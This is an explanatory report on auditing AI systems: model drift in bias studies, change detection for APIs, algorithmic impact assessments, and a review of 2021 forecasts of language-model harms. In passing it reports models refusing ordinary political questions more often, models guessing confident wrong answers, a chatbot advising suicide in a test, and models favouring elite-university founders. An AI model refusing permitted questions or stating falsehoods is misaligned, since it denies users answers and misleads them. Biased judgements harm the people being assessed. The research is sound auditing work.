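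In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two ways an audit of a provider's model can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the name but changes how the model behind it works, for example by adding a safety filter. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it brought back its Fable 5 model with a new filter. In product drift, the provider retires or replaces the model. For example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026.

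Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks.

### The same startup, a year later

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read the same short pitch for a language-learning app, with only the founder's name and university varied, and decided whether to invest and how much. Each name suggested a man or a woman from one of six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). The founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). With three names for each combination of sex and origin, there were 216 founder profiles.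 Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per model.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls over 13 months. By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired the models tested in 2025, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used. Of the original four, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

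GPT-4.1 still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the average advantage had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. In 2025 it had also given more money to founders with French names than to those with White American names, but that difference had disappeared. The prompts were identical, so their wording cannot explain these changes.

The evidence for these individual changes is weaker than it appears from the figures. A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was significant on its own once Facchini treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample and corrected for the number of tests. The joint test also relies on an approximation that can produce too many false positives with so few names.

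GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities hardly changed in the five-week repeat, which is somewhat reassuring. But a single repeat cannot show how much a model's results normally vary. Facchini also did not record which model version answered in 2025, so the cause could be version drift or an unannounced model replacement.

The next table compares each 2025 model with the one its provider offered a year later. It shows how much more money founders from elite universities received on average, counting a refusal as zero. Both OpenAI figures come from September 2026. The figures in each of the other pairs are a year apart.

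| Provider | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €13,000 | €25,000 |
| Google | €32,100 | €21,100 |
| DeepSeek | €31,400 | €75,100 |
| Mistral | €24,100 | €19,700 |

All four successors had a different overall pattern of effects from the models they replaced. On the university preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

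DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much founders received to which founders got funded. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, even though the total advantage had more than doubled.

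Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which Facchini first tested in September 2026, changed even faster. Its preference for elite founders was worth about €37,000 in September and nearly twice that in October, although the model's name, its settings and the version label on its answers were the same. Anthropic's documentation records no change in that period. The preference in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to halve over the same five weeks, but it had also shifted between the first and second half of a single run, so the drop may be ordinary instability.

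In October, Facchini added five more pitches, including a delivery-routing service, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The preference for elite universities was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other models, the preference was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as strong for one pitch as for another. The figure for the language-learning app would therefore have been a poor guide to the figure for the physiotherapy app, even over the same two days.

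An employer or investor may get little warning before a model changes. Facchini read the contracts and documentation of the five providers and Together AI and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, but each gave three months' notice for the model in this study. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Anthropic states its 60-day notice period in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms. Google states no minimum for stable models. Together AI may give only three days' notice before it redirects a model name to another model.

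### Does the bias belong to one model or to many?

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias that persists over time, even though the evidence for it covers one model on one date. The suggested reason is that providers train their models on similar text and refine them in similar ways. If investors have long favoured graduates of famous universities, models from different companies may all learn to favour them too.

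The results fit this explanation. On the language-learning pitch, every model favoured elite founders in all 16 runs across five providers. But Facchini chose this preference as a test case partly because it was large and common to all the models, so its persistence is less surprising than a randomly chosen bias's would be. Facchini also worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. And a founder's university is some evidence of their education, so a model may have a defensible reason to consider it. A preference for one race over another has no such justification, and providers may be more likely to notice it and train it away.

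Hiring tests give mixed support. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared models from ten providers before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. Post-training shifted callbacks against older applicants in eight of the ten models, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all ten. This looks like a bias shared by a class of models, and it suggests that similar training methods, and not only similar training text, can spread a bias.

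Racial preferences have been less stable. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured White names, its later GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference. Two Meta models released a few months apart also differed. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no gap. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) tracked bias in invented characters across five OpenAI models and found that it often rose again in later ones, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

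Preferences for women are more consistent. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured female candidates, but notes that the direction of the bias may depend on how the auditor frames the task.

The idea of a class-wide bias is useful, but an auditor has to show that each bias is class-wide, and do so separately for each kind of decision. Facchini's proposal to audit classes instead of single models would make the evidence last longer, but a finding about a class can still go out of date if providers all change their training methods, so auditors would still have to test new generations. A class audit would also leave the size of the bias in any one product unknown.

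### New generations of open models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores carry over between generations of open-weight models. The study gave 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one model generation to the next, compared with an estimated 2.2 points from chance alone. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. A buyer who relied on the second generation's score when installing the third would have expected a score 22 points too high.

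All the models were small, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the standard ones. Some generations were also larger than their predecessors, but the average change was still 7.7 points when Fan and colleagues left those out. The study shows that one generation's score should not be applied to the next without a new test, but it cannot show how quickly the scores of commercial models go out of date.

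### Which updates leave fairness unchanged?

An audit result can stay true after a model is updated. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and an update raises both rates by ten points. Thousands of people get a different answer, but the gap is still ten points. An auditor who certified only that gap would not need to withdraw the result.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out when an auditor can certify such updates in advance. Their main measure is statistical parity, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

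gap = |P(favourable decision in group A) − P(favourable decision in group B)|.

In this framework, the owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the owner might switch to. In a weak audit, the auditor has to find one of those models with the same gap as the current one. A strong audit requires finding all of them, and the owner could then switch to any of these without changing the audited result.

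Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible for any finite set of models, given enough data, but not for every infinite set. The data needed for a weak audit of an infinite set depends on the set's complexity, which they measure with what they call the SP dimension. Earlier work by Yan and Zhang required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the audit's test cases, which prevents cheating but also rules out almost any real update.

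The provider would have to describe its future models before building them, which would be difficult in practice, and none of the contracts Facchini read even requires notice of a change. The measure also doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. If the bank approved 50% of men and 60% of women after the update, the gap would still be ten points, although the disadvantage had moved from women to men.

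An auditor can instead compare the old and new models after an update. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows how easily this comparison can go wrong, even when both models judge the same people. Suppose the old model correctly identifies 50% of the qualified applicants in both groups, and the new one identifies 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by five points. In a sample of 2,000 qualified people from the first group and 500 from the second, chance alone will make the old model's rates differ by about two points on average. The auditor should therefore expect to measure an increase of only about three points.

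Averaging ten such samples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error. Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits and analysed the same data with two standard methods for calculating a margin of error. One method gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. The other gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones, including 13 false reports of reduced disparity. Someone who wanted a clear answer would prefer the second method, although a larger share of its verdicts were wrong.

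They recommend that auditors state beforehand how large a change would matter, and that they report each group's rates as well as the gap, because a gap can shrink when the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better. Their comparison requires running the old model on new cases, which is impossible once the provider has retired it.

### Cheap ways to notice a silent change

Checking whether a model has changed is far cheaper than auditing it again. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate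 slightly even when the model has not changed, so the team compared each day's averages with the next day's.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The team monitored 189 endpoints (each a specific model from a specific provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

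That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random and at the same rate everywhere, about 58% of endpoints would change at least once during the year for which New York accepts an audit. The actual rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to none at OpenAI. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI does not contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the monitoring covered only the second half of 2025. The team could not confirm most of the changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details, and two others did not reply.

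Only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned probabilities. The later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the answer. It searches for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first tokens. Even a tiny change in the model can then make it produce the same token every time. The method costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and the team found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. In 23 days of monitoring, they saw lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. They confirmed one of these from Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

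These methods can detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the model now treats people differently. For example, running the model on a new type of computer chip might register as a change without altering any hiring decisions. A provider could also evade detection by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model, though it would risk embarrassment if anyone found out.

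### When to audit again

The table sets out the main remedies.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | One full audit a year | Anything that changes between audits |
| Re-audit after a change | A full audit each time | Changes that nobody announces or detects |
| Version records | Little, if the provider supplies the version | Changes under the same version label |
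| Continuous monitoring | Repeated queries all year | Questions and groups outside the test set |

A yearly audit is easy to schedule and enforce, but Facchini's results give no reason to think a year is the right interval. Fan and colleagues favour a new audit after every materially new release, which they define as any change to a model's weights (its learned parameters), size, instruction training or way of processing text. This rule suits product drift better than version drift, because providers usually announce product drift somewhere. For version drift, the employer would also need a detector, and one that reacts to every small change could make the rule very expensive.

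Version records would at least let an auditor check whether the audited model made a particular decision. Facchini wants every answer to carry the model's name and a technical fingerprint, and auditors to keep their exact prompts. These records are worth having because they take so little effort to keep, but a model's behavior can change while its label stays the same, as happened when Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders nearly doubled.

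Continuous monitoring measures behaviour directly. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their AI Watchman project, which asks language models about hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, it recorded a week-long rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the rise or, if run that week, reported the higher refusal rate as the model's normal behaviour.

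Metaxa and Engler name cost as the most immediate obstacle, because they have to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Running Facchini's test of a single pitch on one model every week would take 280,800 calls a year, more than the entire 13-month study. Experts interviewed for *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) also thought continuous assessment was possible only to a limited extent.

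An audit result can also become outdated when the model stays the same. Brecker and colleagues give the example of the grocery service Instacart. The accuracy of its system for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 because the pandemic had changed how people shopped. Hiring software could fail in the same way if different kinds of people began to apply. Version records and change detectors would not reveal such failures.

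The most sensible arrangement is probably for an employer to run a cheap detector every hour, repeat a small bias test when it goes off, and pay for a full audit if the results have changed. The employer would also need a scheduled audit using recent applicants, to catch changes in who applies. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid the provider's changes by keeping the version it audited, but it would then have to maintain the system itself and give up later improvements, including any that made the model fairer.

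## Impact assessments made before a system is used

Audits and change detectors only help once a system is running, and by then the first people it misjudges may already have lost money or a job. An impact assessment is a structured account of a system's likely effects, written before anyone uses it. AI ethics researchers have promoted these assessments since at least 2018, so they do try to look ahead, though usually at one system in one organisation.

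### From environmental law to algorithms

The model for these assessments comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970. Before a federal agency builds or approves a major project, it must describe the likely effects on the environment and consider alternatives, though it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one. Governments later applied the idea to privacy, and since 2018 EU law has required a similar assessment before an organisation uses personal data in high-risk ways. Public bodies also have established procedures for assessing how a policy will affect equality and human rights, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*.

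In 2018 the AI Now Institute in New York proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. Under its plan, an agency would disclose a system before acquiring it, assess its likely effects on fairness, invite public comments and give outside researchers access. People could also challenge an assessment they thought inadequate.

### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes, or helps officials make, an administrative decision about a client. Canada adopted the self-assessment and disclosure that AI Now proposed, but not the public comment period. People can challenge a decision, but the directive gives them no procedure for challenging the assessment.

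The department fills in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
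| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level and what the department must do. The requirements below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
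|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | Human | Human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system has a risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53%. This puts it in level III, where a human must make every final decision. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%. This moves it to level II, where it can decide cases by itself.

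An expert must review any system at level II or above, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department choose the reviewer, which is similar to a company picking its own auditor.

The effect on people counts for less than a third of the total score, so a system with the maximum score for impact and nothing in any other area would reach only 31%, or "moderate impact". In practice it would also collect points for its data. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer. The second assessment should correct some of this, because the department should know more about the system by then.

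### One completed assessment

Canada's employment insurance programme recalculates a claim when new information arrives, which happens about 300,000 times a year. To reduce the backlog, the employment department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers would concentrate on the claims where the model predicted a change, and the programme could close the other files.

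In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the system scored 30 points under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which placed it at level I. Eighteen of the points came from the questions about data, including four for using personal information and four for connecting to other computer systems. The department rated the effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", and each rating added one point.

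The department gave weak reasons for those ratings. It pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical work under six questions. In two of them, it was supposed to justify its ratings for rights and for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy.

The answer on economic interests is more informative. The worst case it describes is a claimant who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. The department says the model is 90% accurate at identifying unchanged claims, but this could mean two things. If 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, then 1,000 of every 10,000 closed files would be wrongly closed, and some of those claimants would be owed money. If the model instead finds 90% of all unchanged claims, the number of wrongly closed files is unknown.

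Staff spot-check a random sample of closed files, and an officer will recalculate any claim if the claimant asks. But the department does not have to give notice of a level I system, so someone who is owed money may have no reason to ask. The department also reported that it had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The requirement covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not have to do an assessment.

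Before first using a system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies a national regulator. Unlike in Canada, no points total determines what happens next.

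The Article 27 duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027, so there are no compulsory assessments to study yet.

The Netherlands has piloted a similar assessment. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommends exploring whether and how to align it with Article 27, and considering how to streamline the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Sharing one assessment would save effort, but it could miss the main danger, because two offices with identical software could do very different amounts of harm. In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, for example, much of the harm came from a strict repayment rule rather than the risk score.

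### Late, thin and rarely checked

Canadian departments were slow to comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which the Treasury Board itself had written. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Departments had often left the early assessments to their IT staff, though the quality had since improved.

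Canada's first federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025, lists 409. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% were for internal use. Comparing the 22 assessments with the 409 systems would greatly exaggerate any non-compliance, because many of these systems play no part in decisions about clients and the two counts are more than a year apart. Outsiders can't calculate how many departments skipped an assessment without knowing how many systems needed one.

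An impact assessment can come years after a system is first used. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began piloting a system for sorting visitor visa applications in 2018, starting with applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a parliamentary briefing, dates the algorithmic impact assessment to January 2022. The delay was not necessarily a breach, because the pilot started before the directive existed and the assessment covers a later project for all overseas applicants. IRCC says that nobody has ever found it non-compliant. But the published peer review also dates from 2018 and, as IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, does not cover everything in the directive.

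*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that since 2023 departments have had to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials doing older kinds of assessment often start late and do the minimum, though much of its evidence comes from academic journals, which tend to be more critical.

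Impact assessments can also lack detail. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment invited a long answer. IRCC had rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", arguing that the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse anyone. Das and colleagues compared this rating with Reddit posts in which applicants described waiting months for a decision while a job offer or the birth of a child approached.

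Those posts are good evidence that waiting matters to applicants, but weak evidence that the algorithm harmed them. Officers make every refusal, the study did not test whether the system made anyone wait longer, and only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas. The better-supported criticism is that IRCC judged the system mainly by whether it could refuse people, although sorting applications can also affect who waits.

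### Did anyone foresee the harm?

The clearest case of harm after a Canadian assessment involves ArriveCAN, the app that travellers used during the pandemic to show proof of vaccination. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* dates the app's assessment to October 2021. Eight months later, a new version of the app wrongly told about 10,200 vaccinated travellers to quarantine and warned them of fines of up to $5,000.

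According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, the assessment concerned the software that scanned proofs of vaccination. The fault was outside that software. If people using Apple devices saved a partly completed form and returned to it later, the app recorded them as not exempt from quarantine. Border officers used a separate program that showed their correct status, so they let the travellers through, but the app sent them quarantine orders anyway. Even an excellent assessment of the scanner could have missed this, and having a human check each case did not help because the officers' decisions did not control whether the app sent the orders.

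The border agency had, however, anticipated the harm. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) reports that, two months before the faulty release, the app's contact page had a form for vaccinated travellers who were receiving quarantine notices. The agency ran more than 1,800 test cases on the new version without catching the error. The commissioner concluded that the agency should have tested more rigorously for the mistakes that would hurt people most.

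One case cannot show how well assessments predict harms. To measure that, researchers would have to collect old assessments, list the harms that departments expected, and check years later which of them occurred and which unlisted harms did too. They would also need to find out what each department changed, because if an assessment leads a department to prevent a harm, the prediction will look wrong. Neither the ArriveCAN investigation nor the study of the visa system was a test of this kind.

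Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, noted that organisations had released many of the best-known impact assessment questionnaires without publishing any evaluation of them. In their experiment, 38 students worked in teams during an 80-minute class to assess an imaginary video chatbot, using a Canadian questionnaire, one from Microsoft or one from the US government. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose chatbot, and half assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

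Afterwards, half the students had changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Several also raised concerns that no student had listed beforehand, such as job losses. But every student filled in a questionnaire, so the experiment cannot separate the questionnaire's effect from the effect of discussing the product with a team. It also did not test whether the students' concerns were right.

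Students found all three questionnaires harder to apply to the general-purpose chatbot, because the possible harms depended on what people would use it for. This seriously limits assessments of language models, which a single organisation may use for dozens of tasks.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Critics object more fundamentally to who controls the assessment. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 Data & Society report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, argues that assessors decide which effects count as impacts and how to measure them, so an impact is not simply a harm that someone has measured. Nobody has to answer for the harms assessors leave out, and the people most likely to know about those harms often have no part in the assessment.

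The classroom experiment supports the first part of this argument. The five students who named stereotyping as a top concern after the exercise had all used Microsoft's form, which explicitly mentions it. Only the US government's form had a question about children, and several students who used that form became concerned about children. Whoever writes the form therefore greatly influences which harms get attention.

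In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst worried about how companies would carry out required assessments. Because a company wants to limit its legal liability and get its product to market, its staff may gradually turn an open question about social effects into a procedure they can complete safely, even if no one acts in bad faith. The result could resemble audit-washing, with a completed form treated as proof of responsibility.

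A points system may add to the temptation to give convenient answers. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* explains that the Canadian designers wanted departments to see where they were accumulating risk so that they could reduce it. But a department could use the same information to work out which answers would lower its score. One student in Johnson and Heidari's experiment asked for a way to see which other choices would have produced a lower score.

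Defenders of impact assessments can answer some of these criticisms. Selbst himself still favoured assessments, because even a company that learns little from one has to document its choices, and regulators can use those records to write better rules. This works only if regulators see the records and companies write more than boilerplate. In its *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* (2025), the Law Commission of Ontario says that an assessment was never meant to work alone and needs audits, oversight bodies and legal remedies around it.

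Affected people can also take part in assessments. San José, California, tested cameras and software that could detect potholes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how its researchers worked with the city's privacy office on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope. In Europe, Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, call for public participation in the new assessments that the Act requires. Critics object that assessments leave out affected people, and participation answers this objection only if the organisation is willing to change or drop the system in response.

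### Ethics about technology that does not exist yet

An impact assessment needs a particular system and a particular user. Some ethicists write instead about systems that companies have not yet built, and critics have objected to this on moral and epistemic grounds. The philosopher Seth Lazar's 2025 essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* sets out these objections and answers them.

The moral objections to taking powerful future AI seriously are that doing so helps companies advertise it and draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. A related complaint is that writers who focus on the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the more likely futures in which society changes a great deal but survives. The epistemic objection is that people predict badly, especially when they infer a technology's social effects directly from its properties. Lazar's examples include early claims that the internet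 would inevitably trap everyone in echo chambers and that fake content from language models would by itself destroy democracy.

Lazar replies that a conditional statement about what would follow from a capability does not promote that capability. He also argues that whether attention to future risks reduces attention to present ones is an empirical question that critics have not settled. This is a fair point about attention, but critics of AI safety also complain about money and talent, which are more obviously limited.

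He also argues that waiting is dangerous when a technology is advancing fast, can reach the public soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. His example is discrimination by machine learning. He says it has done less harm so far than the research might have led readers to fear, and he credits researchers who exposed the problem early and proposed remedies. He may be right, but he offers no measurement, and the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. Many of the best-known warnings also came from audits of systems already in use, such as COMPAS, so they are a better example of early reaction than of foresight.

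He proposes keeping to what he calls the technological horizon, meaning the futures that people can understand reasonably well from present AI and institutions. Within it, the ethicist's task is to identify features of a plausible system that would make a particular harm or benefit more likely in the world as it is, not to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users will enter an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they will tend to concentrate power further. Other forces could outweigh that tendency, and governments or designers could act against it.

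This claim is more modest than a forecast and less specific than the step-by-step threat models that AI safety researchers use. It is also harder to prove wrong, because if power does not become more concentrated, Lazar can say that something else outweighed the tendency. The claim is testable only if Lazar also says how strong the tendency should be and what would count against it.

The hardest case is what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society and have capabilities that are difficult to anticipate. He thinks ethical work on it is probably feasible and urgent, because it will likely resemble today's systems in design, come from the same companies, and arrive in a world whose main institutions are still recognisable. Even if he is right, those institutions might not stay recognisable for long after it arrives, and he accepts that it would then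 be a mistake to treat them as fixed. By his reasoning, someone who expects a different kind of technology, or a very different society by the time it appears, should conclude that such work is neither feasible nor urgent.

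## What the ethics literature predicted about language models

Lazar wants ethicists to think about AI systems before companies build them. Two groups of researchers did something close to this for language models in 2021, and enough has happened since to check their predictions.

Twenty months before ChatGPT appeared, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned of the risks of building ever larger models. The linguist Emily Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru of Gender Shades and other colleagues. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks. Its team, almost all of them at the AI company DeepMind, later published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022).

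Most of the harms the two groups named have persisted or appeared since, but many were already visible in 2021. Both groups foresaw much less about what the models would be able to do.

### The scoring rule

For each harm, we need to know what the researchers said, whether it was specific enough to turn out wrong, whether anyone had already seen the harm, and what has happened since. Researchers who correctly warned about a known problem deserve credit for judging that it would last, but not for foreseeing it. A harm they deliberately left out counts as neither a correct nor an incorrect prediction.

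Weidinger and colleagues make the third question easier to answer because in 2021 they labelled each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The 11 observed risks had evidence from existing models, and the 10 anticipated risks were ones they thought likely enough to deserve attention.

| Harm | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
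| Stereotypes and unequal performance | Warned | Observed | Observed |
| Confident falsehood | Warned that fluent text misleads | Observed | Observed |
| Leaked training data | Warned | Observed | Observed |
| Energy use | Warned | Observed | Observed |
| Disinformation | Warned | Anticipated | Observed |
| Fraud and scams | Not mentioned | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Reliance on human-like systems | Warned in general terms | Anticipated | Anticipated |
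| Hidden labour | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out |
| Fake images | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out |

Weidinger and colleagues could label a risk "observed" even if no one had been hurt. For the risk that bad medical advice would cause material harm, their example was a test in which a chatbot told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. The labels also depended on judgement. In 2022 they moved disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed", although they had already cited their main examples of fake news written by models in 2021. They also moved unequal access to the technology from "observed" to "anticipated".

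### Harms that researchers had already seen

Bender and colleagues made the fairly safe prediction that models would reproduce and even amplify the prejudices in their training text. In one test from that period, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

Stereotyped output has persisted. In early 2026, Balestri asked image generators from Google and OpenAI for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being". Each generator received each prompt 400 times. The analysis classified the people in more than 96% of the 3,200 pictures as white (Balestri, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026).

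But Google's generator mostly produced women and OpenAI's mostly men, which is harder to explain if models simply absorb the dominant view on the web. The results of the hiring tests are hard to explain for the same reason, since several recent models slightly favoured Black names or women. Developers' later training may have caused both patterns. Weidinger and colleagues expected unfair bias to recur "unless corrective action is taken", but they did not predict that a correction might go too far. Their warning that models would work less well for speakers of some dialects has held up better, as the test of Amazon's shopping assistant showed.

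They expected that making language models larger would not be enough to stop the models from stating falsehoods, because a model learns which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge it introduced in November 2025, to measure how often models guess. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only one model answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, yet at maximum effort Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

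That does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. If a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 35, it gives about 21 wrong answers and declines to answer 14 times. A model with a low rate isn't necessarily knowledgeable. In Artificial Analysis' results from around September 2026, a very small model had the lowest rate, 1%, while the highest accuracy of any model was 67%.

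Other leading models guess much less often. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Weidinger and colleagues were right that the problem would persist as models grew, but the range suggests that developers can reduce it substantially. Weidinger and colleagues also suspected that models learn no patterns that reliably separate truth from falsehood. But a model that answers many factual questions correctly and usually declines to answer when it would have been wrong must have learned some patterns of this kind.

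The size of the problem also depends on who measures it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its own hallucination figure for the earlier GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said the changes made the numbers its best estimate of performance. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 59%, which comes from a different test of a later model and covers only questions that model got wrong or declined to answer.

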